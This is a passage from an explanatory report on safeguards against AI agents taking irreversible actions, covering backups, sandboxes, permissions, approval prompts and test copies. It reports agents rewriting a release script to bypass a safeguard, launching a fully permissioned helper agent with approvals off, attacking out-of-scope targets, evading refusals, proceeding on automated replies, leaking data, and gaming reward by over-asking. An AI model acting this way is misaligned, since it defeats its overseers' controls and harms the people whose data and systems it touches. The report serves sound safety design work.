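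GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 flags at level 3 or above. GPT-6 Astra received 34, about one in every 1,600 tasks. If each real task independently carried the same risk, Astra would have a 47% chance of at least one such flag in 1,000 tasks. Only some of these flags concern deletion or other permanent changes.

The simulation was not perfect. A judge asked to tell the real ending from Astra's simulated one chose wrongly 42.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In 9.6% of tasks, Astra's reasoning also showed signs that it suspected a test, so it may behave differently in real use.

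### Backups and version histories

In the theory, a backup turns a trap into a bad state with a way out. The owner can restore what was deleted, so the harm depends on how long recovery takes and how much the backup contains. Lemkin, PocketOS and Baude all got their data back. Keeping deleted files for 30 days before erasing them has the same effect, as long as somebody notices the mistake in time.

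A backup protects data only if the agent can't delete it too. Dropbox kept earlier versions of Baude's files where Claude could not reach them. The backup also has to be recent, since it can't contain later work, and the owner has to know about it. PocketOS depended on a copy that its hosting company had never promised to keep.

Backups don't help with some permanent changes, such as leaking a document or sending a customer a message. In the workplace test, most of the errors GPT-6 Astra still made with the confirmation policy were of this kind. It took no destructive actions, but it leaked data in 4.5% of the relevant cases and made unauthorised transactions in 4.3%.

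### Permissions and sandboxes

Permissions remove some of the agent's available actions, so it can't take them even if it misjudges the situation. A sandbox is an enclosed environment that restricts the agent's actions across a whole computer. By default, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex has no network access and can edit only the files in the current project.

The accidents of July 2026 offer some evidence that sandboxing and approval prompts help. Sottiaux found that GPT-5.6 most commonly deleted personal folders when users had given it full access and turned off the sandbox. Vaughan writes that none of the reported deletions happened behind the sandbox or with approval prompts switched on. Neither report allows a fair comparison, because the number of people using each mode is unknown, and those who chose full access may have given the agent riskier tasks.

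A sandbox blocks useful actions as well as harmful ones. OpenAI first released Codex in the cloud without any internet access, but users wanted to decide for themselves whether to allow it, for example because an agent may need to download missing software. A sandbox also doesn't protect the files inside it, so an agent that is allowed to edit a project can still ruin it.

Permissions limit an agent only if the person or program setting them does it well. The PocketOS token gave far more access than its purpose required. In OpenAI's simulated coding work, GPT-6 Astra once encountered a safeguard that allowed releases only from the main version of the code, and it rewrote the release script to make an exception. In another task, it set up an hourly helper agent, gave it every available permission and turned off approval for individual actions. An agent that can change its own restrictions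 can still take the forbidden actions after a few extra steps.

Telling an agent not to take an action is less reliable than making the action impossible. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra very difficult simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked simulated targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Disconnecting the network would have prevented the remaining attacks too.

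### Approval prompts

An approval prompt gives the agent a mentor who can stop a dangerous action before it happens. The workplace test suggests that asking for approval helps most with models that would otherwise often act without authorisation. The confirmation policy reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, but made little difference to GPT-6 Astra's overall rate, which was already low.

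The policy still works only if the agent follows it, and the Replit agent ignored a similar instruction. An approval gate outside the agent is stronger because the command doesn't run until someone approves it.

The mentor can be another model. In OpenAI's Auto-review, a second model checks certain commands that would run outside the sandbox and blocks those it considers unsafe. When OpenAI tested how agents respond to a refusal, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating a similar command. In 0.3% of runs, it exploited a gap that OpenAI had deliberately left in the check's configuration. GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around the refusal. The test doesn't measure how often the reviewing model approves a command it should block.

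Agents respond less well to obstacles that come from the environment, such as a message denying access. In a separate test, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the obstacle in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. The test mostly used low-stakes situations without the usual safeguards, but the PocketOS accident began in much the same way.

The formal guarantees for mentors assume that the mentor always answers. In the hacking challenges, Astra tried to ask the user for permission 81% of the time. But in 27% of cases, it went ahead after receiving only automated messages, and its reasoning sometimes showed that it had recognised them as automated. A designer can prevent this by making the agent wait for the user, but if no answer comes, the task is left unfinished.

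An agent can also ask too often. At one point, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request, because it lost no reward for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer would have edited much less often if they had not noticed this and changed the reward. The formal methods for asking avoid this problem by limiting the number of questions as well as the regret.

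### Test copies

An agent can try actions on a test copy, where errors do no lasting damage, as in the simulators used in training. After the deletion of Lemkin's database, Replit began to separate development databases from production ones automatically. Fortune (2025) reports that the company also added a "planning-only" mode, in which users can work with the agent without risking their live code.

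A test environment must be fully separate from the live one, and the agent must correctly identify which one it is using. Claude Code had a test copy in September 2026, but the copy was linked to the original folder, so the trial affected the original. Claude Opus 5 had a test database and a live one and confused them. A designer can prevent the second mistake by not giving the agent a password for the live database, so that a command meant for the test database fails if it is sent to the live one.

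Even trials during training can affect the outside world if the training environment is not closed off. OpenAI tightened its controls on training and testing after a 2026 incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which earlier models behaved much worse than usual while working on very difficult hacking problems. OpenAI had paused a large training run and restarted it on 28 August 2026, after putting new safety and security requirements in place.
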